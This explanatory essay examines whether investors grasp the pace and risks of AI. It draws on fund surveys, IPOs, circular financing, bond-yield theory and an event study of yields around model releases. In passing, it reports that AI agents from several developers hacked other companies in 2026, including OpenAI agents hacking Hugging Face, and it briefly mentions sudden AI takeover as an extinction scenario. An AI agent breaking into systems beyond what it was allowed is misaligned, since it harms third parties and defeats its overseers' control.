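# Do investors understand the risks of rapid AI progress, and how do their incentives shape AI developers?

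## What the claim says and who finances AI development

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the end of 2026, the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns Elon Musk's AI firm xAI. Their models need chips, data centres and electricity on a scale that few companies can pay for out of their own earnings. *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet* (Ming Lu, 2026) cites an estimate that the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, will spend $800 billion on these in 2026. Much of the money comes from investors, most of whom have no way of judging the technology. This has led to the common claim that investors finance AI without understanding how fast it is advancing or how powerful it is becoming.

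"Investors underestimate AI" can mean at least three things. AI systems may be improving faster than investors think. AI may affect the economy and company profits more than they think. Or it may be more dangerous than they think, up to and including catastrophic risk (the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems).

An investor can be right about one aspect of AI progress and wrong about another. The commentator Richard Hanania grants that people who predicted very fast improvement were correct, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Someone who foresaw today's models in 2024 and bet that they would cause an economic boom would have been right about the speed but would still be waiting for the boom. Someone else might buy Anthropic shares because they believe the business will thrive and its products are harmless. They could be right about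 the business and profit for years before learning whether the products are harmful. An investor who always took rogue AI seriously, but expected the first real cases in the 2040s, would have been surprised in the summer of 2026, when it came out that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had hacked other companies.

### How fast AI is improving

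Staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check these findings.

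OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on tasks from the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed by themselves rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI is evaluating itself here, but the tasks are real and the result is not especially flattering, since agents still failed to complete more than half of them on their own.

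The two measures agree, but neither settles how far AI has come in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks that agents there finish four times out of five are more than thirty times shorter than the benchmark scores imply. He also reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Investors who ignore the test results could therefore underestimate how fast AI is progressing, but relying on those results alone could lead them to overestimate it.

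### Underestimated, or a bubble

On speed, the best case for the claim is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only by a little. Applying these results to investors is a guess, because Todd scored forecasters. A pension trustee probably thinks much as the general public does, while a venture capitalist who spends time with the heads of AI companies may have adopted their optimism.

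Investment commentator Shayne Heffernan (2026) makes the claim about the economy in *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated*. His main example is Alphabet, whose cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. He argues that demand for computing power keeps exceeding supply and that arriving late is the bigger risk, but concedes that not every current valuation is justified.

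The people who think almost everyone underestimates the danger are mostly AI safety researchers. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected this and similar warnings, and added that most people even in this small community expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. These are views about the technology, and finding out whether investors hold different ones requires separate evidence.

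The opposing claim is that investors overestimate AI and have created a bubble, paying more for AI companies than future profits can justify. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reported that 34% of the fund managers Bank of America surveyed in November 2026 named an AI bubble as the chief risk to the world economy, up from 23% a month earlier. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reported that, in the same survey, managers who thought companies were overinvesting in AI outnumbered those who thought the opposite by a record 38 percentage points. But strategists at Morgan Stanley said the spending boom could make 2027 a year to take risks.

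Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, worries about an AI bubble but does not dismiss the technology. He thinks markets expect AI to raise efficiency across the economy from about 2027, but that this will happen much later. He compares AI to the American railways. In 1885 railway shares made up more than 80% of active trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and in the panic of 1893 a third of the railways went bust. Railways did transform the American economy, as their investors expected, but the investors overestimated the profits.

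The economist Robin Hanson is also more sceptical about the technology. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that AI is gaining little traction in most jobs outside mathematics and coding, and that revenue from customers has levelled off far below what could justify current spending. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up 1,300%, seems to conflict with his claim about revenue, although that figure would not reflect a plateau since the summer.

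AI can therefore be both "underestimated" and in a "bubble". Investors could overpay for today's AI companies, underestimate how capable the models will be in three years, and give no thought to the dangers.

### Who puts up the money, and what they stand to gain or lose

Investors supply money mainly by buying shares, which are parts of the ownership of a company, and bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. If a company has assets worth $100 billion and owes its lenders $40 billion, the shareholders have the remaining $60 billion. If the assets triple in value, the shareholders have $260 billion and the lenders still have $40 billion. If the assets instead fall to $30 billion, the lenders take all of it and the shareholders get nothing, but the shareholders don't have to make up the missing $10 billion, because limited liability means they can lose no more than they invested. A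 risky project with a huge possible payoff therefore looks better to a shareholder than to a lender.

Venture funds buy shares in companies that are not yet listed on a stock exchange. They expect most of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses, so they most fear missing the one big winner. Lu reports that AI companies took 81% of a record $300 billion of venture funding worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the robotaxi company Waymo took two-thirds of the total. A venture fund must eventually return its backers' money, so it needs someone to buy its shares.

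Investors usually cash out through an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the general public. Before listing, the company must file a prospectus with the US securities regulator that describes its finances and risks. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed on 19 November at a value of around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI had also planned to list in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing, probably to 2027, after OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. (Source: WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026.)

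Public shareholders gain when the share price rises or the company pays dividends, and unlike a venture fund they can usually sell within seconds. Their exposure to AI varies by company. A share in Anthropic is almost entirely a bet on AI models, while a share in SpaceX is also a bet on rockets and satellites. SpaceX's share price rose from $135 at the listing to over $200, fell to about $108, and then returned to near the listing price. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their shareholders are financing AI with income from an older business, whether or not they intended to. Alphabet's spending has outgrown even that income. Heffernan puts its free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, at minus $9.1 billion for the third quarter.

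Many people own these companies without having chosen them. An index fund buys every company on a list such as the S&P 500, normally in proportion to market capitalisation, which is the share price times the number of shares. According to Lu's figures, seven technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, make up 35% of the value of the S&P 500. If a saver puts $100 into a fund that tracks the index, about $35 is invested in those seven. The fund's manager may think AI shares are far too expensive or far too cheap, but will still hold them because the manager's job is to match the index.

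Suppliers who are also shareholders have a more complicated interest. Anthropic's prospectus included plans to sell a further $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI models run, and Google and Microsoft rent out computing power. Google also builds models that compete with Anthropic's. When a developer grows, a company in this position can profit from both its shares and its sales, many of which are made under compute commitments, long-term contracts for chips and data centres. If the developer fails, the company can lose both its investment and a customer. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has warned about such "circular financing". According to Lu's summary, more than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms, and the recipients spend the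 money on their backers' products. This weakens Heffernan's argument from demand somewhat, because some of the demand for cloud computing may be funded by the companies that sell it.

However well AI turns out, lenders get back no more than their money and the promised interest, so they care mainly about whether the borrower survives. AI-related companies accounted for 2% of new investment-grade bonds (those with a low expected risk of default) in 2023 and 10% in 2026, according to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City that Lu cites. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that when fund managers were asked in November where a credit crisis would most likely start, 38% named the bonds of the hyperscalers and 30% named private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks).

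Employees with stock have the most concentrated position, since their salary and savings depend on the same company. Until the company lists, they can usually sell only when it arranges a sale, so a postponed IPO keeps their savings tied up for longer, a problem an index fund doesn't have. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. Employees also know things about unreleased models that outside shareholders don't.

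### How a price combines beliefs

All these people trade in the same markets, and their trades set prices. According to an October 2025 commentary in The Japan Times, such prices should be taken seriously because they pool the views of many sophisticated investors who are risking their own money. But a view's influence on the price depends on how much money is behind it, not on how many people hold it.

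Take a share that ninety cautious investors, with $1 million each, think is worth $80. Ten enthusiasts, with $21 million each, think it is worth $120. If all of them trade in proportion to their money and to the gap between their own estimate and the price, and if one ignores the discount that buyers want for bearing risk, purchases and sales balance at the average estimate weighted by money:

(90 × $80 + 210 × $120) / 300 = $108

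Nine out of ten investors now think the share is overpriced by $28. The price stays even this low only if the ninety cautious investors sell the share short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Short selling is expensive and dangerous when prices keep rising. If the ninety stay away, the enthusiasts trade only with each other and the price moves towards $120.

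People do not always trade on their opinions either. In the November survey that ranked an AI bubble as the top risk, fund managers were still "overweight" in technology on balance, meaning that those who held a larger share of technology stocks than their benchmark outnumbered those who held a smaller share. A manager whose clients compare results with an index every quarter has good reason to keep holding shares that look too expensive. Survey results can therefore differ from what market prices imply without either being wrong.

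The efficient market hypothesis is the view that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably profit from it. A trader who learns that a share is worth more than its price keeps buying until the price catches up, and people then say the news is "priced in". The economist Eugene Fama gave the hypothesis its standard form in 1970, with three versions of what counts as available: past prices only, all public information, or everything anyone knows, including insiders. Which version holds matters a lot for AI. METR's conclusion about Anthropic was public two weeks before the company's shares began trading, so under the second version the price should have reflected that conclusion from the first day, but not necessarily the redacted evidence behind it.

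The hypothesis can hold even if a price turns out to be badly wrong, as long as nobody could have known better at the time. It does not require the typical shareholder to understand AI, since a few informed traders with enough money may suffice. Even under the hypothesis, a share price reflects only expected payments to shareholders, so harm to other people affects it only if it also hurts the company, for example through lawsuits or regulation.

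The hypothesis is also hard to test, because a test requires a theory of what prices should be. If AI forecasters expect an upheaval and prices don't seem to reflect one, the market, the forecasters, or the theory linking forecasts to prices may be wrong. People tend to believe the source they already trust. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania observes that those who see AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect salvation or ruin listen to people in the industry.

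Share prices are hard to interpret because they mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about which company will win. Bonds avoid some of this problem. A bond's yield is the annual return it gives at its current price. A bond that pays $5 a year forever yields 5% if it costs $100, and about 5.6% if the price falls to $90. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that economists would expect explosive growth from AI to show up in this rate.

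## What long-term interest rates imply about belief in transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that changes economic growth or human survival on a very large scale. The best-known way to check whether investors expect it is to look at the interest rates on long-term government bonds. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, first made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, and later turned it into a paper. It has five steps:

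1. Transformative AI would either make people far richer or kill them.
2. People who expect to be far richer, or dead, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow.
3. When people want to save less and borrow more, the real interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.
4. Traders take what is known about AI into account, because they would make a lot of money by doing so.
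5. Long-term real interest rates are low.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines the good outcome of transformative AI as world economic growth above 30% a year and the bad outcome as human extinction. Bonds are useful for judging what investors believe because expecting either outcome would raise long-term interest rates. If this argument is right, long-term rates imply that bond investors do not expect transformative AI soon.

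### The formula

Someone who saves a dollar gives up some consumption now in exchange for more later. The value she places on that later consumption depends partly on her impatience, ρ (rho). If ρ is 1%, she values a pleasure next year about 1% less than the same pleasure today. The value also depends on the yearly risk of extinction, δ (delta), since she can't use her savings if she dies.

Finally, it depends on how rich she will be. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and economists usually assume that its value to someone who consumes C is 1/C^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how much she dislikes uneven consumption. Doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2.

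Suppose her consumption grows at a steady rate g. If she lends a dollar at the real interest rate r, she has e^(rT) dollars after T years. Each of these is worth only e^(−γgT) as much to her as a dollar today, because she is richer, and impatience and extinction risk reduce its value by a further e^(−(ρ+δ)T). She is indifferent between spending the dollar and lending it when

e^(rT) × e^(−(ρ+δ)T) × e^(−γgT) = 1

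Taking logarithms and dividing by T gives

r = ρ + δ + γg

At a higher rate she would want to lend more, and at a lower rate she would want to borrow. People cannot all borrow at once, so the rate settles where the typical saver wants neither to lend more nor to borrow. Economists call this the Ramsey rule, and Chow and colleagues use a version that includes extinction risk in ρ. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, no extinction risk and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew growth was about to become 30%, the rate would be 31%. Real rates in Chow and colleagues' data never went above 5%.

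### What a 20% chance does to the yield

Nobody is certain of such a boom, and uncertainty makes a very large difference. Suppose a bond pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, and nothing before then. Under the assumptions above, it yields 3%, so it costs $40.66 today.

Now suppose investors know that growth will jump to 30% in year 10 and stay there. By year 30 they will be about 490 times as rich as they are today, so another $100 will hardly matter to them. They would pay only 15 cents for the bond, which is a yield of about 22%. If they instead give the boom a 20% chance and otherwise expect growth of 2%, they pay the weighted average:

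0.8 × $40.66 + 0.2 × $0.15 = $32.56

The yield is then only about 3.7%.

A 20% chance of extinction by year 30 has almost exactly the same effect. The bond is worth $40.66 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, so it costs $32.53 and again yields about 3.7%. This matches the formula, since a 20% risk spread evenly over 30 years is a δ of about 0.74% a year.

Investors average what the bond is worth to them in each possible future. The boom can at most make the bond worthless, so growth of 60% instead of 30% would hardly change the price. Putting the average growth rate into the formula is therefore a mistake. With a 20% chance of the boom, expected growth over the 30 years is about 5.7% a year, which would suggest a yield of 6.7%.

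| Chance that investors assign | Yield if they expect the boom | Yield if they expect extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 5% | 3.17% | 3.17% |
| 10% | 3.35% | 3.35% |
| 20% | 3.74% | 3.74% |
| 50% | 5.30% | 5.31% |
| 90% | 10.57% | 10.68% |
| 100% | 21.67% | nobody buys the bond |

The table also applies to minority beliefs. If γ = 1 and everyone can trade freely, the bond's price is the average of what investors think it is worth, weighted by their wealth, much like the share price in the earlier example. So if investors who are certain of the boom hold 5% of the wealth and everyone else expects normal growth, the yield rises by 0.17 percentage points.

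In practice, nobody could detect a small change in investors' belief in transformative AI from interest rates, because rates also move for other reasons. The 30-year real yield in the United States rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022, and Chow and colleagues think inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy are much more plausible causes than AI. If AI alone had caused the rise, it would have meant that investors went from giving transformative AI no chance to giving it a 45% chance of arriving within 30 years. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a boom or extinction in the next couple of decades, but very poor evidence about whether they think the chance is zero or 10%, or whether a small group of them is convinced.

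### Long timelines or a market error

Chow and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation, using the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's published probabilities of transformative AI. These are 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year until 2036 and 4% a year until 2052, or slightly more than 60% in total. They assumed that transformative AI would cause extinction in 15% of cases and economic growth of 30% a year in the rest. Under these assumptions, the 30-year real interest rate in their model was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible.

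Shorter timelines (forecasts of when such AI will arrive) had much larger effects. A 50% chance by 2032 added 6.5 percentage points to the rate, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13. A 20% chance by 2043 added only 1.1 points, and a 10% chance added 0.5.

The actual 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The authors concluded that the market was "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years and probably did not expect transformative AI even within 30 to 50 years. The first claim is convincing as evidence that investors were not confident in such short timelines, since an extra 6.5 points would be hard to miss. The claim about 30 to 50 years is weaker. Even without AI, their model's rate was 1.2 points too high. They attribute this to the model's simplicity and ask readers to look at how much AI changes the rate, not at its level. But nobody can observe what the rate would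 be if investors had never heard of AI, and an error of 1.2 points in that baseline is as large as the effect of a 30% chance of the boom.

Their model also shows that the interest rate is a poor guide to which outcome investors expect. Raising the share of cases ending in extinction from 0% to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so an investor who expects paradise and one who expects extinction would make nearly the same bond trade.

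Other people soon used the argument. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 as "utterly at odds" with the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do everything people can) within 20 years. But in the formula, a one-year yield depends only on growth and extinction risk during that year, so the 30-year yield, which was still 1.6%, is much better evidence. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March of that year, covers why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates, so rates apparently still puzzled people who expected a boom. For any later yield, a rise of half a point corresponds to about a 14% chance of transformative AI within 30 years, all else equal.

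The paper offers two explanations for the low rates. Either transformative AI is a long way off, and people who expect it soon should take market prices seriously, or the market is wrong and investors can profit from its mistake. The paper leans towards trusting the market, and gives examples of traders being remarkably perceptive. After the first hydrogen bomb tests became public in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible supplier before any official finding. In both cases, investors had to work out which company a recent event would affect, which is a different kind of problem from forecasting something unprecedented over 30 years.

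There is also a third explanation, that investors do expect transformative AI and the theory is wrong about what this does to interest rates.

### Growth and interest rates in 89 countries

To test the theory, Chow and colleagues used professional forecasters' predictions of growth and inflation over the next ten years, from surveys covering 89 countries and about 30 years. For some countries, they had yields on inflation-linked bonds, which are already real interest rates because the bonds' payments rise with prices. For the larger sample, they subtracted the inflation forecast from the yield on ordinary 10-year bonds. They then removed an estimate of the government's default risk.

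Measured with inflation-linked bonds, real interest rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher in countries where forecasters expected growth to be one point faster. In the larger sample, the difference was only about 0.2 points. The paper gives more weight to changes over time, which are less affected by errors in measuring the level of the rate. When expected growth rose by one point, the real rate rose by 0.53 points on average, and by between 0.2 and 1 points depending on the type of bond and the period.

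Growth expectations explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in these changes. The authors also found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They warn that these periods overlap and that growth in the four countries moves together, so the graphs contain far fewer independent observations than they appear to.

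Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and interest rates. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), those studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The choice of bond matters because a central bank slows the economy when it raises short-term rates, so high rates can cause low growth over a year or two even if high expected growth causes high rates over 20 years. A 2026 version of the paper by Chow and colleagues again finds a positive relationship.

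This evidence doesn't establish causation. The 2023 version of the paper described a planned but unfinished test using news about patents, which changes expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. Expected growth was also nowhere near 30% in any country in the sample, so applying the result to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

The exact size of the effect makes little difference to how much a 20% chance of the boom raises the yield. An average of 0.53 suggests that γ is about ½. With that value, the worked example starts at a yield of 2%, and a 20% chance of the boom raises it to 2.7%. The increase is nearly the same as before because that chance still removes most of one-fifth of the bond's value. Only the yield when the boom is certain changes a lot, from 22% to about 11%.

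No comparable evidence links extinction risk to interest rates, so the argument relies on studies of how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But someone who expects to die early can still save for her children, and she would lose that reason to save if she expected everyone to die.

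The Cold War might have been a better test, but the forum post and the paper's summary give conflicting accounts of it. According to the post, people who feared nuclear war more saved less, while most of the evidence in the summary indicates that they saved more.

### When belief in AI would not raise rates

Extinction risk raises interest rates, but the risk of a catastrophe that people survive lowers them, because a safe bond is worth more to people who have become poorer. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI wrecks the economy and leaves them consuming half as much in 30 years as they do today. The bond in the worked example then yields 1.6% instead of 3%. If they also see a 20% chance of the boom, it yields about 2%, which is still lower than if they expected no effect from AI, even though they now see a 40% chance that it transforms the economy.

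Chow and colleagues acknowledge the general point that a change that raises average growth can lower interest rates if it also makes growth uncertain enough. They are right that the risk of extinction raises rates in all the models they review. But many of the feared AI catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a coup, would leave most bondholders alive. Low rates therefore don't show that investors are ignoring catastrophic risk.

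Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect also depends on what growth consists of. If growth means more of the same food and furniture, people soon have enough and an extra dollar loses its value. If it means things that money cannot buy today, such as another 50 years of good health, people may want to save as much as possible for that future. In the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one participant grants that this weakens the argument but doubts that it refutes it, because most investors who expected AI to make them richer would probably still expect an extra dollar to matter less. That seems reasonable for moderate growth, but it is hard to be confident that it would hold at 30% growth. A similar problem arises if people mainly care about being richer than their neighbours, since a boom that lifts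 everyone would leave their relative position unchanged.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models of who would own the gains from AI, with opposite results. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will replace all human labour and that the wages will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when this happens. If the share is proportional to wealth, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more of the AI labour.

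Everyone therefore wants to own as much capital as possible before the transition. Bonds don't count towards the share, so people will only hold them if they pay much more than before. The one-year interest rate is 9.85% with Cotra's forecasts and 16.34% with forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years. Without the competition for wealth, it would be about 3% in both cases. The competition also raises the 30-year rate to about 12%, from 7.2% or 5.7% depending on the forecasts.

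In Maresca's model, people save more because of AI, but interest rates still rise. If the model were right, the low rates of recent years would be even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI. But it has households saving about 80% of output, which Maresca calls extreme. It also depends heavily on treating bonds and capital differently. A real investor with $10 million in government bonds can sell them and buy shares in an afternoon, so it is strange that her bonds give her no advantage in the model.

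Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* reproduces the abstract of Maresca's later paper, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year but the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields on bonds of every maturity fall slightly, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

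Andrews and Farboodi explain how this can happen. The gains from AI go to people who own shares and other risky assets, while many of the people who determine the price of safe bonds depend on wages. If they expect AI to take their jobs, they expect to become poorer while the country becomes richer, so they save. As a rough illustration using the formula with ρ = 1% and γ = 1, a worker who expects her own consumption to fall by 1% a year would accept a real interest rate of zero, regardless of average growth.

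Chow and colleagues anticipated an objection about inequality. They replied that wealthy people count for more in the market, so if a small elite expected to become extremely rich, its wish to spend early would largely determine the interest rate. They also doubted that 30% growth was possible without benefiting everyone. Maresca's result casts doubt on the first reply, but if shares return 20 percentage points more than a loan costs, their owners have a very strong incentive to borrow and buy more shares, which would push the interest rate back up. The rate stays low only if something stops them, such as the risk of losing everything in a crash or lenders who refuse to lend that much.

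Other economists have suggested reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. Rich people save a larger share of their income, so a boom that mostly benefits them could increase the supply of savings. Faster growth would also bring the government more tax revenue and make its bonds safer. But companies that expect AI to make investment more profitable may borrow more, which raises rates. The claim that belief in transformative AI must raise interest rates therefore looks too strong. It holds if investors expect extinction or widely shared abundance, but may fail if they expect mass unemployment, a survivable catastrophe or a very uncertain boom.

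### Why believers may not move the price

Even if the theory is right, people who expect transformative AI have to act on that belief before interest rates change. One objection is that hardly anyone borrows money because they expect the world to end, but Chow and colleagues give an example in which doing so would make sense. If there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and the interest rate is zero, someone who borrows $10 today will repay $5 on average. She should keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100%.

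But no bank offers her this deal. A homeowner can perhaps take out a bigger mortgage, but only up to her lender's limit and at a rate well above what the US government pays. She also has to consider the 50% chance that she survives and owes the money. The paper argues that households don't need to borrow this way themselves, because rates will reflect AI as long as investors in financial markets expect it, even if consumers never think about it.

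That leaves professional traders, who can bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds short. Chow and colleagues calculate that a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds would lose about 60% of its value if real rates rose by three percentage points, and that betting against mispriced US government bonds alone could earn $1 trillion. They also report that one prominent believer in transformative AI, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, had written publicly that he was or had been short 30-year government bonds.

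The trader profits only when other investors change their minds, and has to keep the position open until then. If borrowing the bond fund's shares costs 4% a year, the fees use up the entire 60% profit after 15 years. If real rates first fall by two percentage points, the fund rises by roughly 40%, and the trader has to put up more collateral or close the position at a loss. The authors agree that the trade is risky and say it is not a free lunch.

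Investors who bet correctly on transformative AI may also get little benefit from their winnings. If AI kills everyone before other investors notice the danger, the bet never pays off. Chow and colleagues answer that this would require both a very sudden AI takeover and investors who remain oblivious until the end. But the bet can be unattractive even with a longer warning. In the comments under their post, one reader imagined ending up with a fortune and three years of normal life left. If AI causes an economic boom instead, the problem is similar but milder, because the money arrives when everyone is already rich. An investor who expects this might prefer to spend more now, or to buy shares in AI companies as a hedge, as Chen (2026) proposes in *Hedging the Singularity*.

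Other commenters questioned whether traders had thought about the matter. One argued that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find no discussion of AI timelines and interest rates, and that prices cannot reflect a forecast nobody has made. Others replied that this makes no difference, because traders who dismissed transformative AI and traders who never considered it would both miss out on profits if it is coming.

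They also argued about whether markets had been slow to react to Covid-19. One commenter's household was stocking up on supplies on 6 February 2020, two weeks before American share prices began to crash. Another pointed out that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading. If investors treat AI the same way, interest rates will not rise until growth visibly accelerates, and so would be a poor early warning.

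Some large bond investors now consider how AI will affect interest rates. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by PIMCO, one of the world's biggest bond managers, notes the common expectation that AI will raise rates but argues that it may lower them over the next several years, because people will save more as a precaution and government finances will improve. It cites the fall in long-term yields around the release of new AI models. At least for PIMCO, low interest rates are compatible with taking AI seriously.

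## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

In May 2026, the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2007. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts blamed heavy borrowing by technology companies, fear of inflation and changing expectations about the central bank. AI companies' borrowing can therefore raise yields even if bond investors have no opinion about transformative AI.

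A change in bond yields over a few weeks is easier to interpret than their level. People's impatience and their dislike of uneven consumption both enter the interest-rate formula but hardly change in that time, so they drop out when one subtracts the yield before an event from the yield after it. If an economic model's baseline is 1.2 percentage points too high, the error is the same on both days and cancels. Other news, such as inflation figures or a war, still affects the change. Event studies average the change over many similar events, which removes most of this effect if the other news arrives independently of the events.

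### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi did an event study of AI model releases. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. On each date, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model.

The researchers tracked yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They started before the release because some people learn about a model early. METR, for example, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. On average, yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities. The fall usually started 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower 30 trading days after it. For a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a 10-basis-point fall in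 yield raises the price by about 2%.

Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so many of these periods overlap. For example, 25 February 2025 was one trading day after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. In their regression, Andrews and Farboodi model that day's change in yields as the sum of a typical "one day after" effect, a typical "two days before" effect and the effects of any other nearby releases. They then add up the typical effects for every day to get the total change around a release. This method is only fully correct if all releases affect yields in the same way, and they call it an imperfect solution.

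The paper separates good news about AI progress from bad by using Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a single system has to pass a Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, handle robotic tasks and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases but not around the 13.

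### Could the falls be chance?

Yields rise and fall all the time, so any 30 dates will show some average change. In their permutation test, Andrews and Farboodi drew random trading days, matching the number of real releases in each year, and measured the change in yields around these fake dates. They repeated this 5,000 times. If very few of the fake sets show a fall as large as the real one, the p-value is low. If releases had no effect, a p-value below 0.05 would occur at most one time in 20.

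The permutation test assumes that a release was equally likely on any trading day within a year, which is doubtful if developers rush to release their own models when a rival launches one. The time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the release dates fixed and sliding the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, which breaks any link between the two. It assumes instead that changes in yields followed the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so the authors had to leave out every model released after 7 July 2025.

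They tested bonds of many maturities, and some of these would probably have low p-values by luck. The p-values in this table correct for that:

| Releases | Trading days before and after | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
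| Forecast moved later | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

There is fairly good evidence that yields fall around releases, but weaker evidence that they stay lower for six weeks. For all releases together, neither test shows a significant fall over the six weeks.

Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved. This is a more direct test than comparing the two groups, because a strong result for one and a weak result for the other do not prove that the groups differ. Over the shorter period, the rankings had a correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries, so yields tended to fall most when the forecast moved forward most. The corrected p-value across all the bonds was 0.003. Over the longer period, the correlation was only 0.17 and could easily be chance.

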